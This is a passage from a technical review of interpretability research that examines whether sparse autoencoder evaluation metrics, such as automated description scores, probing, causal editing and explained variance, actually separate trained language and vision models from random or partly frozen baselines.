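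None of these comparisons shows whether the model uses the property, even when the probe reads a single latent of a sparse autoencoder. Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, removes the directions that predict a property and measures how the model's behaviour changes. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) recounts that the method's random baseline removes the same number of directions, chosen at random, and that Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy did not correlate with the property's importance to the task.

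## Sparse autoencoders trained on networks with random weights

Hewitt and Liang compared their probes on ELMo with probes on an untrained network, and sparse autoencoders can be tested the same way. If latents reflect what a language model has learned, an autoencoder trained on a model that has learned nothing should produce worse ones. Heap and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained the autoencoders normally on language models with random weights, whereas the autoencoders of Korznikov and colleagues have random parts.

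### Five versions of each model

Pythia models are transformers, which first look up a vector for each token, called its *embedding*. Each layer then adds its output to that vector, and the running total is called the *residual stream*. Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on the residual stream at many layers, using five versions of each model.

| Version | Embeddings | Weights of the layers |
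|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Learned | Random |
| Re-randomised throughout | Random, one fixed vector per token | Random |
| Untrained | Values before training | Values before training |
| Noise control | A new random vector at every occurrence | Learned |

The re-randomised versions have new weights drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained weights in each matrix. The untrained version is the model as its developers saved it before the first training step, and its weights may differ greatly in size from the trained ones. In the noise control, a word such as "cat" gets a different vector each time it occurs, so the layers receive no information about the text.

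Each autoencoder had 64 latents for every dimension of the residual stream, or 262,144 for the largest model. At most 32 latents could be active on any one token. The training data were 100 million tokens of ordinary text.

### How a description gets its score

Heap and colleagues drew 100 latents at random from each autoencoder. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 then described each latent and tested the description, using the procedure of Paulo and colleagues. In the main test, called fuzzing, the scoring model receives further passages that activate the latent. Some have marks on the tokens where the latent is active, and others have marks on tokens where it is inactive. The model has to distinguish the two kinds using only the description.

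EleutherAI, the research group that developed the procedure, described an early version in July 2024. That version tested each description on seventy passages, seven from each tenth of the latent's range of activity. In five of every seven passages the marks were correct, and in the other two they were on randomly chosen tokens where the latent was inactive.

Heap and colleagues report the result as an AUROC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the probability that the scoring model rates a randomly chosen correct marking above a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

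Fuzzing is easy when a latent is active on a single token. One latent in layer 24 of a re-randomised model was active on "tasks", both in a text about earning cryptocurrency online and in one about mitochondria. Its description mentioned tasks, responsibilities and jobs. The scoring model can score well just by checking whether the marked word is "tasks".

The test also does little to penalize descriptions that leave out the context. EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". If the explaining model describes it simply as the word "stop", that description can still get a perfect score, because every correctly marked passage has "stop" marked and the wrong marks fall on other words.

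Detection, which involves judging whether a whole passage activates the latent, can expose the mistake, but only if the test includes "stop" in some other context. EleutherAI used twenty random passages in which the latent was inactive. If a word makes up one in 10,000 tokens, there is about a 6 per cent chance that it appears in twenty passages of 32 tokens. Detection is stricter with a word like "the", which most passages contain. Paulo and colleagues warn that a description that gives the right tokens but not their contexts can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection, especially if the tokens are common.

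The scoring model also makes mistakes. In EleutherAI's early trials, it did badly at recognising the wrongly marked passages, and the group suspected the task was too hard for it.

### Similar scores with and without training

Heap and colleagues found that the random and trained models had similar fuzzing scores at most sizes and layers, and the detection curves looked much the same. The noise control scored near chance, as expected, because no description of a text can predict activity in layers that never received the text. The control shows that the procedure does not give pure noise high scores, but it is a very easy baseline to beat.

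Reconstruction measures gave similar results. The random models' explained variance was generally much closer to the trained model's than to the noise control's. The re-randomised models resembled the trained model more than the untrained model did, perhaps because their weights were similar in size to the trained model's.

One standard measure of an autoencoder is how much the language model's next-token predictions worsen when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the residual stream. A random model predicts very poorly with or without the replacement, so this measure could not be used to compare its autoencoder with a trained model's.

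The similarity in scores persisted when Heap and colleagues trained some autoencoders on a billion tokens, or varied the dictionary from 16 to 128 times the width of the residual stream. They also trained a deliberately poor autoencoder on the billion-parameter model, with only twice as many latents as dimensions and four active at a time. Its reconstructions were clearly worse, but its descriptions scored about as well as those of the full-sized autoencoders. Some failures do lower the scores. When an autoencoder was trained on only a million tokens, its scores fell sharply in the later layers.

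A sample of 100 latents is too small to rule out small differences. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, for example, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.02. The experiment can therefore show only that the average scores of trained and random models are within a few hundredths of each other.

### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues suspected that the similar scores came from very different features. They published a small random sample of latents from the largest model, including nine from its random versions. In the top passages shown, each of the nine was active on a single token.

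Some of these latents were active on the same text regardless of its meaning. One in layer 20 was active on "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and the company Stark Raving Solutions. Another, in the untrained model, was active on "trainers" whether the word meant sports coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. A latent in layer 28 was active on the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname Dovlatov, but its description, about nouns and adjectives "found in various contexts", did not mention those letters.

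To measure this on a larger scale, they took the passages that activate a latent most strongly and added up its activity on each distinct token. If $p_t$ is the share of the total that falls on token $t$, the *token entropy* is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t .$$

A latent has an entropy of 0 bits if it is active only on "tasks", and 2 bits if it is equally active on "return", "back", "retreat" and "reversal".

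Token entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models it stayed lower and did not rise in this way. Token entropy therefore distinguished the trained models from the random ones, while the interpretability score did not.

High entropy alone does not indicate abstraction. Latents in the noise control had high entropy at every layer, but they were active on many unrelated tokens and their descriptions scored poorly. In the random models, descriptions tended to score worse as entropy rose. Only the trained model had a group of latents that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

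Low entropy does not prove that a latent is trivial either. The latent for "stop" after "don't" or "won't" has an entropy of 0 but depends on context. EleutherAI's scrambling test can distinguish it from a latent that responds to every "stop" by placing an activating token among 19 random ones and checking whether the latent is still active. In GPT-2, a substantial share of the latents in early layers stayed active, which indicates that they ignore context.

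Training may even lower a model's interpretability score. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, the trained version's scores appeared to decline in the later layers. If features there are more abstract, they are also harder to describe in a phrase, so a lower average score may result from the learning that the autoencoder is supposed to uncover.

### Where the sparse structure comes from

An autoencoder can find sparse features only if each representation can be rebuilt from a few directions. Heap and colleagues consider two explanations for why this is possible in a random network. The text may already have a sparse structure that random layers preserve, or the random layers may create such structure themselves.

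The argument for preservation is simple for a single matrix multiplication. Suppose the input is $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ is a long vector with few large entries, the columns of $D$ are the corresponding directions, and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon .$$

The vector $z$ is unchanged, so the output is exactly as sparse as the input. Only the directions differ, and an autoencoder learns them from the data anyway.

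Text is an extreme case of sparse data because each position contains exactly one token. The embedding at a position can be written as $Ez$, where $E$ has one column for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens and $z$ has a single 1. This holds whether $E$ is learned or random. A latent that points along one column can detect that column's token, and the largest dictionaries in the experiment had about five latents for every token. Since each layer adds to the residual stream rather than replacing it, a trace of the embedding can survive to the end. In the noise control, a token has no fixed column, so a latent cannot detect it this way.

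Heap and colleagues tested both explanations on artificial data. They generated points in 256 dimensions from 512 known directions, with about five active per point, and confirmed that an autoencoder could recover these directions almost perfectly at a suitable sparsity penalty. They then passed the points through a small random network with one hidden layer and, for comparison, did the same with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and standard deviation.

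Before the data passed through the random network, autoencoders needed much less activity to reconstruct the structured points than the noise, at the same explained variance. Afterwards, they needed only slightly less. The network had apparently made its output fairly sparse whatever the input. The same happened with GloVe, a set of word vectors learned from how often words occur together. Both the word vectors and the matching noise became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through a random network.

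Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more in language models. Sparsity created by random layers could help explain the good reconstructions, but a high interpretability score also requires a latent's activity to follow some pattern in the text. The sparse structure of the tokens supplies such a pattern directly, and the many single-token latents suggest that it accounts for much of the score.

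### An earlier experiment on a one-layer model

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic had already used a random network as a baseline in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They studied a one-layer transformer using an autoencoder with 4,096 latents. To make the baseline, they shuffled the entries within each of the transformer's weight matrices, which keeps the same numbers but destroys their arrangement. They concluded that training creates a richer structure than the distribution of tokens in the text does alone.

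Their automated score did not support this conclusion. It measured how well Claude could use a description to predict a latent's activity on new text, and the median was higher for the random network. Many of the random network's latents were active on only one token, even when their activity was weak, and these were easy to predict. The rest responded to a mixture of unrelated things and scored about as low as ordinary neurons. Among latents that were not tied to a single token, the trained network scored higher.

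The overall score can rank the random network above the trained one even when its latents score no higher in any category. Suppose, hypothetically, that single-token latents score 0.95 in both networks, while the other, harder latents score 0.78 in the trained network and 0.65 in the random one. If single-token latents make up 20 per cent of the trained network's dictionary and 60 per cent of the random network's, the overall averages are 0.81 for the trained network and 0.83 for the random one.

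Other measures in the same study favoured the trained network. In one, Claude used a latent's description to predict which tokens the latent makes more likely to come next. Half of the candidate tokens were ones the latent promotes and half were random, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The median accuracy was 74 per cent for the trained network's latents, 53 per cent for its neurons and 50 per cent for the random network's latents. The random network's output weights are unrelated to the text that activates its latents, so a description of that text cannot help Claude predict which tokens they promote.

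A human annotator also preferred the trained network's latents. This evidence is less independent than it appears, because the rating partly depended on whether a latent's effect on the next token made sense. The random network's latents got no points on this criterion, even when it was clear which inputs activated them.

Heap and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Karvonen and colleagues in which training did make a difference. It used models trained on records of chess games. Researchers can check a chess feature against facts about the board, such as whether there is a knight on f3, without asking a language model for a description. Such facts usually depend on many earlier moves, so a latent that recognises only the current token would do badly.

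### True but trivial features

The 2023 experiment and the nine published examples support the earlier objection that high scores for a random network's latents can be accurate. On this view, Heap and colleagues revealed a problem with averaging the scores rather than with sparse autoencoders.

The revised version of the paper largely accepts this. The original was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* and suggested that the method gives limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. The ICLR 2026 version has a title about automated metrics. It states that autoencoders may well capture more in trained models than in random ones, and claims only that a high average score does not show that they do.

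The narrower claim still matters for anyone who relies on the score, because an average of 0.8 across a dictionary's descriptions does not show whether its latents detect legal arguments or the word "the". Reporting the score separately for single-token latents, as Bricken and colleagues did, would remove much of the ambiguity.

Trained models also have single-token latents, which may be useful there. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, counted them in published dictionaries. Under a strict definition, GPT-2 Small had 364 among 294,912 latents, and 91 per cent of these were in the first layer. Looser thresholds that also admit fragments of words raised the count to 7,171. The concentration in the first layer is consistent with the low token entropy that Heap and colleagues found in the early layers of trained models. In their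 random models, by contrast, eight of the nine single-token examples came from later layers.

Cho and colleagues then deleted such latents from several models, choosing those whose directions closely matched a token's embedding. In 178 of the 208 layers tested, deletion significantly lowered the model's score for that token. A latent for "tasks" in a trained model can therefore help the model predict words, even if a latent in a random model would get the same description.

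### Later comparisons

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on GPT-2 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised GPT-2 could again achieve high detection scores, but their latents were less reproducible across random seeds. About half of the latents from the trained model had a close match in at least 95 per cent of the runs with other seeds, compared with very few from the random model.

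This is puzzling if the latents of random networks mostly detect single tokens, since the tokens are the same in every run. Each run may cover a different selection of tokens or group them differently, because GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and the dictionaries had fewer latents than that. They had 16,384 if the random model had the same settings as the main experiment. In the trained model, latents that failed to recur also tended to concern spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their descriptions, compared with 11 per cent for latents that recurred reliably.

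Comparing features directly also distinguishes trained networks from randomised ones. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) made this comparison on the smallest Pythia model, with the same dictionary size and sparsity as Heap and colleagues. Features from the trained and randomised versions had little in common, while features from separate autoencoders fitted to the trained version were more similar to each other. Training the model therefore changed which features the autoencoder found, but the low similarity does not show which set better explains the model's predictions.

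## Sparse autoencoders with random parts, and with known true features

Nobody knows which features a real language model uses, so researchers can't check a dictionary against them. Korznikov and colleagues therefore generated artificial representations from features they had chosen and counted how many an autoencoder found. They also trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping part of each autoencoder random.

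### Looking for 3,200 known features

The artificial representations have 100 dimensions, and the true features are 3,200 random directions. In the simpler version, each feature is active with probability 0.00625, so about 20 are active at a time. A representation is the sum of the active directions, each multiplied by a random positive strength. The autoencoders have 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, which match the number of true features and the average number active.

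The test covered four designs. TopK keeps the 20 largest latents on every input. BatchTopK keeps the largest across a batch of inputs, so the number kept can vary between inputs. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and sets values below it to zero. Matryoshka, here a variant of BatchTopK, also requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the input without the rest.

Korznikov and colleagues counted a feature as recovered if a dictionary direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK recovered 3, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka did no better, although all three explained about 67 per cent of the variance.

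A rough calculation shows how a dictionary can reconstruct this well without containing the features. In 100 dimensions, the best-aligned of 3,200 random directions has a cosine of about 0.35 with any given vector. Subtracting the projection onto that direction removes $0.35^2$, or 12 per cent, of the vector's squared length. If each step removed 12 per cent of the remainder, 20 steps would remove $1 - 0.88^{20}$, or 92 per cent. An autoencoder has to select all its latents at once, so it will do worse, but 67 per cent is well below that figure.

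TopK's success shows that the features could be found. Korznikov and colleagues attribute it to the strict limit on how many features can be active for each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions, but this is only a conjecture. The number of truly active features varies between inputs with a standard deviation of about 4.5, which BatchTopK should handle better than TopK.

In a second version, the features' frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million inputs to 6 in a hundred, because real features also differ greatly in frequency. Each of the four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most frequent.

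Very rare features count as much as common ones in these percentages. With this distribution, the most frequent 9 per cent of features account for about 59 per cent of all activity, and the most frequent 43 per cent for almost 99 per cent. An autoencoder can therefore explain most of the variance with correct features and still miss most of the true features, including rare ones that someone may be looking for.

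### SynthSAEBench

The features in this test are independent of each other, which real features probably are not. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and many belong to trees, in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is. The recommended dictionary has 4,096 latents, too few to recover every feature. The benchmark measures how cleanly each latent tracks one feature.

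Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treated each latent as a detector for its closest feature. The best autoencoder design, Matryoshka, reached an $F_1$ of about 0.88. Logistic regressions trained on the true labels reached 0.974 for the 4,096 most frequent features, so the representations contained more information about the features than the autoencoders extracted.

They also tested Matching Pursuit, a design that subtracts one direction at a time, as in the calculation above. It explained the most variance of any design but recovered features poorly. When the features had to share fewer dimensions, its explained variance rose while its recovery fell. Better reconstruction then indicated that the autoencoder was exploiting the overlap between features.

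Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four designs on this benchmark, with 20 or 100 active latents. The recovery columns give the average of the largest cosines between true and learned features.

| Design | Explained variance, 20 active | Recovery, 20 active | Explained variance, 100 active | Recovery, 100 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
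| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

TopK again recovers the most. The other designs do poorly, but they score above the roughly 0.15 that a random dictionary of similar size to the feature list would get.

Matryoshka ranked first in one team's study and last in the other's. Chanin (2026) later trained 35 autoencoders on the benchmark for an audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, including BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka designs. Their average cosines with matched features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The teams used different training settings and slightly different averages, so the low figures in the table may reflect one training recipe more than the designs.

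A high cosine similarity is also limited evidence of recovery, because it compares only decoder directions, while the encoder determines when a latent is active. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that a latent can have the right direction and still almost never be active when its feature is present, because other latents outcompete it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's $F_1$ score would detect this.

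### Three partly random autoencoders

For real language models, Korznikov and colleagues trained three baselines alongside ordinary autoencoders. The *frozen decoder* keeps every dictionary direction at its random starting value and trains only the encoder. The *frozen encoder* keeps the encoder's directions random and trains only the thresholds and the decoder. The *soft-frozen decoder* lets each dictionary direction move as long as its cosine with its starting value stays at 0.8 or above. After every training step, the procedure pulls back any direction that has moved too far.

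They used two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, with 32 latents per dimension, or 73,728 for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. They drew random directions either uniformly or from a normal distribution with the covariance of real representations. The second method favours directions along which the representations vary most, so it is not completely random.

The table shows BatchTopK autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma, with 160 active latents.

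| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder, uniform | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.562 |
| Frozen decoder, covariance | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder, uniform | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

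According to the abstract, the baselines match trained autoencoders in probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72), and the introduction adds reconstruction (0.79 against 0.85). The baseline figures for reconstruction and editing come from the soft-frozen decoder, but the probing figure comes from the frozen decoder with covariance-based directions. No single baseline in the table comes close to the trained autoencoders on every measure.

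Fully freezing parts of the autoencoder clearly hurt reconstruction. With JumpReLU in place of BatchTopK, the best frozen decoder explained 0.578 of the variance and the frozen encoder 0.609, compared with 0.852 for full training. On Llama with BatchTopK, the frozen decoder and encoder explained only about 0.43 and 0.42, compared with 0.805 for full training. Even the soft-frozen decoder explained only 0.699.

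An autoencoder with a frozen decoder can reconstruct better if it is allowed to use more latents. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained such autoencoders on image networks with a sparsity penalty instead of a fixed number of active latents. On one layer of SigLIP, the autoencoder with a frozen decoder left 14.0 per cent of the variance unexplained, not far from the 9.6 per cent left by the one with a trained decoder. But it used 929 active latents per image patch, compared with 223 for the other.

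For each concept, such as a profession or a programming language, the probing test picks the latent whose average activity differs most between positive and negative examples, then fits a linear probe to it. Guessing gives 0.5. Chanin repeated this test on one fixed autoencoder and calculated that two single runs must differ by at least 0.035 before the difference is reliable, so the gap between 0.721 and 0.692 is too small to interpret.

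With five latents, the required difference drops to 0.012. The frozen decoder trails full training by 0.052, and the soft-frozen decoder trails it by 0.126. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps are larger here and suggest that trained latents complement each other better. Their summary uses the less sensitive one-latent result.

**Causal editing.** RAVEL tests whether latents can change one fact without disturbing others. The experimenter encodes "Paris" and "Tokyo", replaces some of the latents for Paris with those for Tokyo, and decodes the result back into the language model. After a successful edit, the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language of Paris. Training determines which latents to replace. The score is the average of the share of intended changes that occur and the share of other facts that stay the same.

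An edit with no effect would score about 0.5, because it makes none of the intended changes and leaves everything else intact. The frozen decoder scored barely better, at 0.55 to 0.56. Only the soft-frozen decoder matched full training. On the other Gemma layer and on Llama, even the fully trained BatchTopK autoencoders scored just 0.512 and 0.533, so their close match with the baselines there is uninformative.

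GPT-4o-mini described 200 randomly chosen latents from each autoencoder and used each description to distinguish 50 passages that activate the latent from 50 that do not. The abstract gives interpretability scores of 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for full training. An earlier version of the paper gives 0.88 for the soft-frozen decoder and reports that only about 30 per cent of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7. The best latents of these two baselines included some for words expressing kindness, for future events and deadlines, and for sports teams.

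### How random is a direction with a cosine of 0.8?

The case for random baselines now depends heavily on the soft-frozen decoder, so it matters how much its directions can learn. At the limit, a direction has the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u ,$$

where $r$ is its random starting value and $u$ is a direction at right angles to $r$ that training can choose freely. The angle between $d$ and $r$ is 37 degrees.

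In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or 0.02. So a random start is almost perpendicular to any given feature, and training can point $u$ almost exactly at it. The result has a cosine of about 0.6 with the feature, nearly 30 times the typical value for a random direction.

A dictionary can do slightly better by choosing a favourable start. The best of 73,728 random directions has a cosine of about 0.09 with a given feature. Moving it to the limit raises this to

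$$0.8 \cdot 0.09 + 0.6\sqrt{1 - 0.09^2} \approx 0.67 .$$

Korznikov and colleagues argue that the soft-frozen decoder cannot learn meaningful directions. They calculate that the probability that any latent can reach a given true feature is below $10^{-315}$, and conclude that the baseline works through "vanishingly small adjustments" to random directions. The calculation is correct for an exact match, but it does not rule out a latent reaching a cosine of 0.67 with a true feature. That is too low to count as recovery in their artificial test, but far above chance.

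Several latents can also share the same learned part. If $m$ latents with perpendicular random parts have the same $u$ and are equally active, the learned parts add up while the random parts partly cancel. The cosine between their sum and $u$ is

$$\frac{0.6\,m}{\sqrt{0.36\,m^2 + 0.64\,m}} ,$$

which is 0.83 for four latents and 0.92 for ten. With 160 latents active at a time, an autoencoder has room for such groups. Whether soft-frozen autoencoders form them is untested.

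From uniform random starts, the frozen decoder explains 0.430 of the variance, the soft-frozen decoder explains 0.785, and full training reaches 0.852. Letting the directions move by up to 37 degrees thus closes about five-sixths of the gap between the frozen decoder and full training. This suggests that much of the soft-frozen decoder's performance is learned, so it would be more accurate to call this baseline partly trained than random.

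Korznikov and colleagues chose the limit of 0.8 after watching an ordinary JumpReLU autoencoder train. After 5 per cent of the training steps, it already explained 0.80 of the variance, compared with 0.86 at the end, although most directions were still close to where they began. After 10 per cent, the cosines between the directions and their starting values clustered around 0.8. They see this as a sign of *lazy training*, in which a network improves while its weights hardly move. Yehudai and Shamir studied this regime with random features. But if ordinary directions also keep a cosine of about 0.8 during much of training, the soft-frozen limit constrains the autoencoder only slightly, and the two versions should score similarly.

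An experiment in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) fits this reading. Noël trained six TopK autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B from the same random start. One had a free decoder, two had soft-frozen decoders with limits of 0.8 and 0.9, and three had other changes to the training. Noël then deleted single latents and measured the effect on the model's next-token predictions.

Researchers usually measure this effect at the token where the latent is most active, but that token was the same in two of these autoencoders for only 13.9 per cent of latents. With this method, 7.6 per cent of the variance came from latents whose relative effects differed between autoencoders. When Noël measured all six at the same tokens, this share fell to roughly zero. So for the 93 latents in the comparison, freezing the decoder softly made little difference to which ones mattered most. The comparison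 is biased towards agreement, because it includes only latents that were active at the same tokens in all six.

### Scores that ignore the decoder

A frozen-decoder model has another weakness as a baseline for probing and interpretability scores. Both scores depend only on when latents are active. The encoder determines this, and it is still fully trained.

Chanin demonstrated this on one of Google's published Gemma Scope autoencoders, which has 16,384 latents and takes its input from the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. One damaged copy had its decoder directions shuffled among the latents. Another had entirely random weights and a threshold set to keep as many latents active as in the original.

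| Autoencoder | Probing, five latents | Interpretability | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Decoder shuffled | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| All weights random | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder ruins reconstruction and causal editing but does not lower probing or interpretability scores, so a useless dictionary can still score highly on either. The frozen decoder's good probing result also does not show that random features are as good as learned ones, because training still determined when its latents are active.

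For these two scores, the frozen encoder and the fully random autoencoder are the more relevant baselines, and both do worse than the fully trained autoencoder. In probing, the random autoencoder's score is still about two-thirds of the way from chance to the trained score. Chanin warns that a casual user might mistake it for a weak but meaningful autoencoder.

Probing can also be too easy to distinguish better autoencoders from worse ones. On the artificial data of SynthSAEBench, a probe on 16 latents detected single features with more than 99 per cent accuracy for almost every trained autoencoder, even though the autoencoders' average cosine similarity with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

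### The best of 73,728 latents

Why does a random autoencoder do so well at probing? The test searches the whole dictionary for the latent that best separates the examples, and a large dictionary offers many chances of a good match. Among $m$ random directions in $n$ dimensions, the largest cosine with a given concept's direction is slightly below

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}} .$$

For Gemma's dictionary, the formula gives 0.099, and the actual value is about 0.09, over four times the typical 0.02.

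Suppose that the averages of the positive and negative examples lie ten standard deviations apart (an invented figure), and that the examples vary equally in all directions. Along a typical random direction, the averages are only 0.2 standard deviations apart, and a threshold classifies 54 per cent of the examples correctly. Along the best of the 73,728 directions, they are 0.9 apart, and a threshold classifies 67 per cent correctly. The only thing learned about the concept is which latent to pick, and that comes from the labels.

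The advantage grows slowly with the size of the dictionary, because $m$ appears only inside a logarithm. The number of dimensions matters much more. If the representations filled only 100 dimensions, the closest match among the same number of random directions would have a cosine of about 0.4 with the concept. Real representations vary far more in some directions than in others, so chance matches are probably better than the calculation for 2,304 dimensions suggests.

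In an earlier version of the paper, Korznikov and colleagues also used the size of the dictionary to explain the interpretability scores. That explanation works less well here, because they drew the 200 latents at random instead of picking the best. For interpretability, the flexibility comes from the description, which the explaining model can fit to whatever passages activate a latent.

### From autoencoders to metrics

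The earlier version drew a broader conclusion, that the editing results undermined claims that sparse autoencoders discover causally meaningful features. It also put TopK's near-perfect recovery in an appendix and called it an artifact of the simplified setting.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude in their ICML 2026 abstract that current metrics are "insufficient to certify" that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. The evidence supports this narrower claim much better, because a high-scoring baseline discredits only the metric. They also specify that three of the four designs failed the artificial test.

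Even the narrower claim holds only for some metrics and some frozen variants. Explained variance and five-latent probing distinguish fully frozen autoencoders from trained ones, and causal editing distinguishes those with a frozen decoder. Later papers often omit these distinctions. For example, Noël cites editing scores of 0.73 and 0.72 to say that "frozen-random baselines" match trained autoencoders, but the 0.73 belongs to the soft-frozen decoder.

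Korznikov and colleagues now recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design, on the same data and with several random seeds, and interpreting the gap on each metric separately instead of giving a single verdict. Li has already used the frozen decoder as a baseline in a test on image networks. He removed a feature from a network, then removed the most similar feature found by a second autoencoder, and compared the changes in the network's output. The second removal closely reproduced the effect of the first for 12 to 70 per cent of pairs, depending on the network, layer and dictionary size, but for no pairs when the second autoencoder had a frozen random decoder.

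The frozen decoder's result of zero is weak evidence about what its latents respond to, because its random directions were almost certain to fail Li's criterion. The criterion allows a squared error of at most a quarter of the original effect. At the layer where the removal takes place, this requires a cosine of at least $\sqrt{0.75}$, or 0.87, between the two directions, however strongly the second latent responds. Among 6,144 random directions in the 768 dimensions of these networks, the best match for a given feature has a cosine of about 0.14.

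## Tests that separate learned features from random ones

Trained features outperform random baselines more consistently on some measures than on others. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons between fully trained autoencoders and partly frozen ones, with three seeds on each side. The trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, but were significantly better at one-latent probing in only 21 and at causal editing in only 20. Explained variance is therefore the most dependable sign of training among the three, but it does not measure whether a feature's name is accurate. A test of a named feature also has to measure either whether the feature responds to what its name describes or what the feature does inside the model.

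### Annotated birds and repainted bellies

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared latents with labels that people had already given to images. They trained autoencoders with 128 to 4,096 latents on two image networks, CLIP and DINOv2, using the CUB bird photographs and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. They counted a latent as on if its value was positive. For each attribute, they found the latent whose on-off pattern best matched the annotations by $F_1$ score, then averaged the scores over all attributes. Another version of the score lets up to three latents represent an attribute together, which helps if one latent responds to striped bellies on sparrows and another to striped bellies on woodpeckers.

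A latent unrelated to the attribute can score above zero. If 10 per cent of the photographs have the attribute, a latent that is always on gets an $F_1$ of 0.18. Untrained autoencoders also score higher when their dictionaries are larger, so Klotz and colleagues subtract these untrained scores when they compare dictionaries of different sizes.

They also carried out the experiment of repainting the belly. An image generator changed one attribute of a photograph, for example from a solid belly to a striped one, while keeping the bird, its pose and the background. The response of an attribute's matched latents is 1 if they turn on, −1 if they turn off and 0 if nothing changes. Let $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ be the average response for attributes that an edit adds, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ the average for those it removes. The score is

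$$\mathrm{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}} .$$

On the birds, latents that always respond correctly score 2, and latents that do not respond to the edits score 0. On COCO, the maximum is 1 because the edits only remove objects.

Klotz and colleagues then computed these scores, and three older ones, for trained autoencoders, an untrained one and random activations.

| Score | What it measures | Untrained autoencoder | Random activations |
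|---|---|---|---|
| Matching score | Fit between latents and annotations | Clearly lower than trained | Clearly lower than trained |
| TAPAScore | Response to an edited attribute | Near zero | Near zero |
| MS | Similarity of the images that activate a latent | Little change | Little change |
| FMS | How well latents predict attributes | Little change on birds, lower on COCO | Little change on birds, lower on COCO |
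| CKNNA | Whether neighbouring images stay neighbours | Higher than trained | Lower than trained |

Random projections tend to preserve distances, while an autoencoder trained to be sparse may distort them. This makes the CKNNA result less surprising, and it means a high CKNNA score is not evidence of learning.

The matching score and the TAPAScore both distinguish trained autoencoders from untrained ones, but they can rank the trained ones differently. For the TopK design on the bird photographs, the matching score rose until the dictionary had 2,048 latents, while the TAPAScore peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. On COCO, the two scores were nearly uncorrelated across autoencoders when several latents could represent an object, and negatively correlated when only one could. Choosing a dictionary by its fit to the annotations might therefore yield one whose latents respond poorly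 when the attribute itself changes. Even the TAPAScore measures only what the latents respond to, not whether CLIP uses them.

### Empty candidates that pass

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) defines error rates for tests of this kind. Let $G(c) = 1$ if a test accepts candidate $c$. The *null acceptance rate* is the share of deliberately empty candidates that the test accepts:

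$$\mathrm{NAR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{V}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{V}} G(c),$$

where $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of empty candidates, or nulls. The *positive acceptance rate* is the same share for candidates known to be genuine. It guards against a test that looks strict only because it rejects everything.

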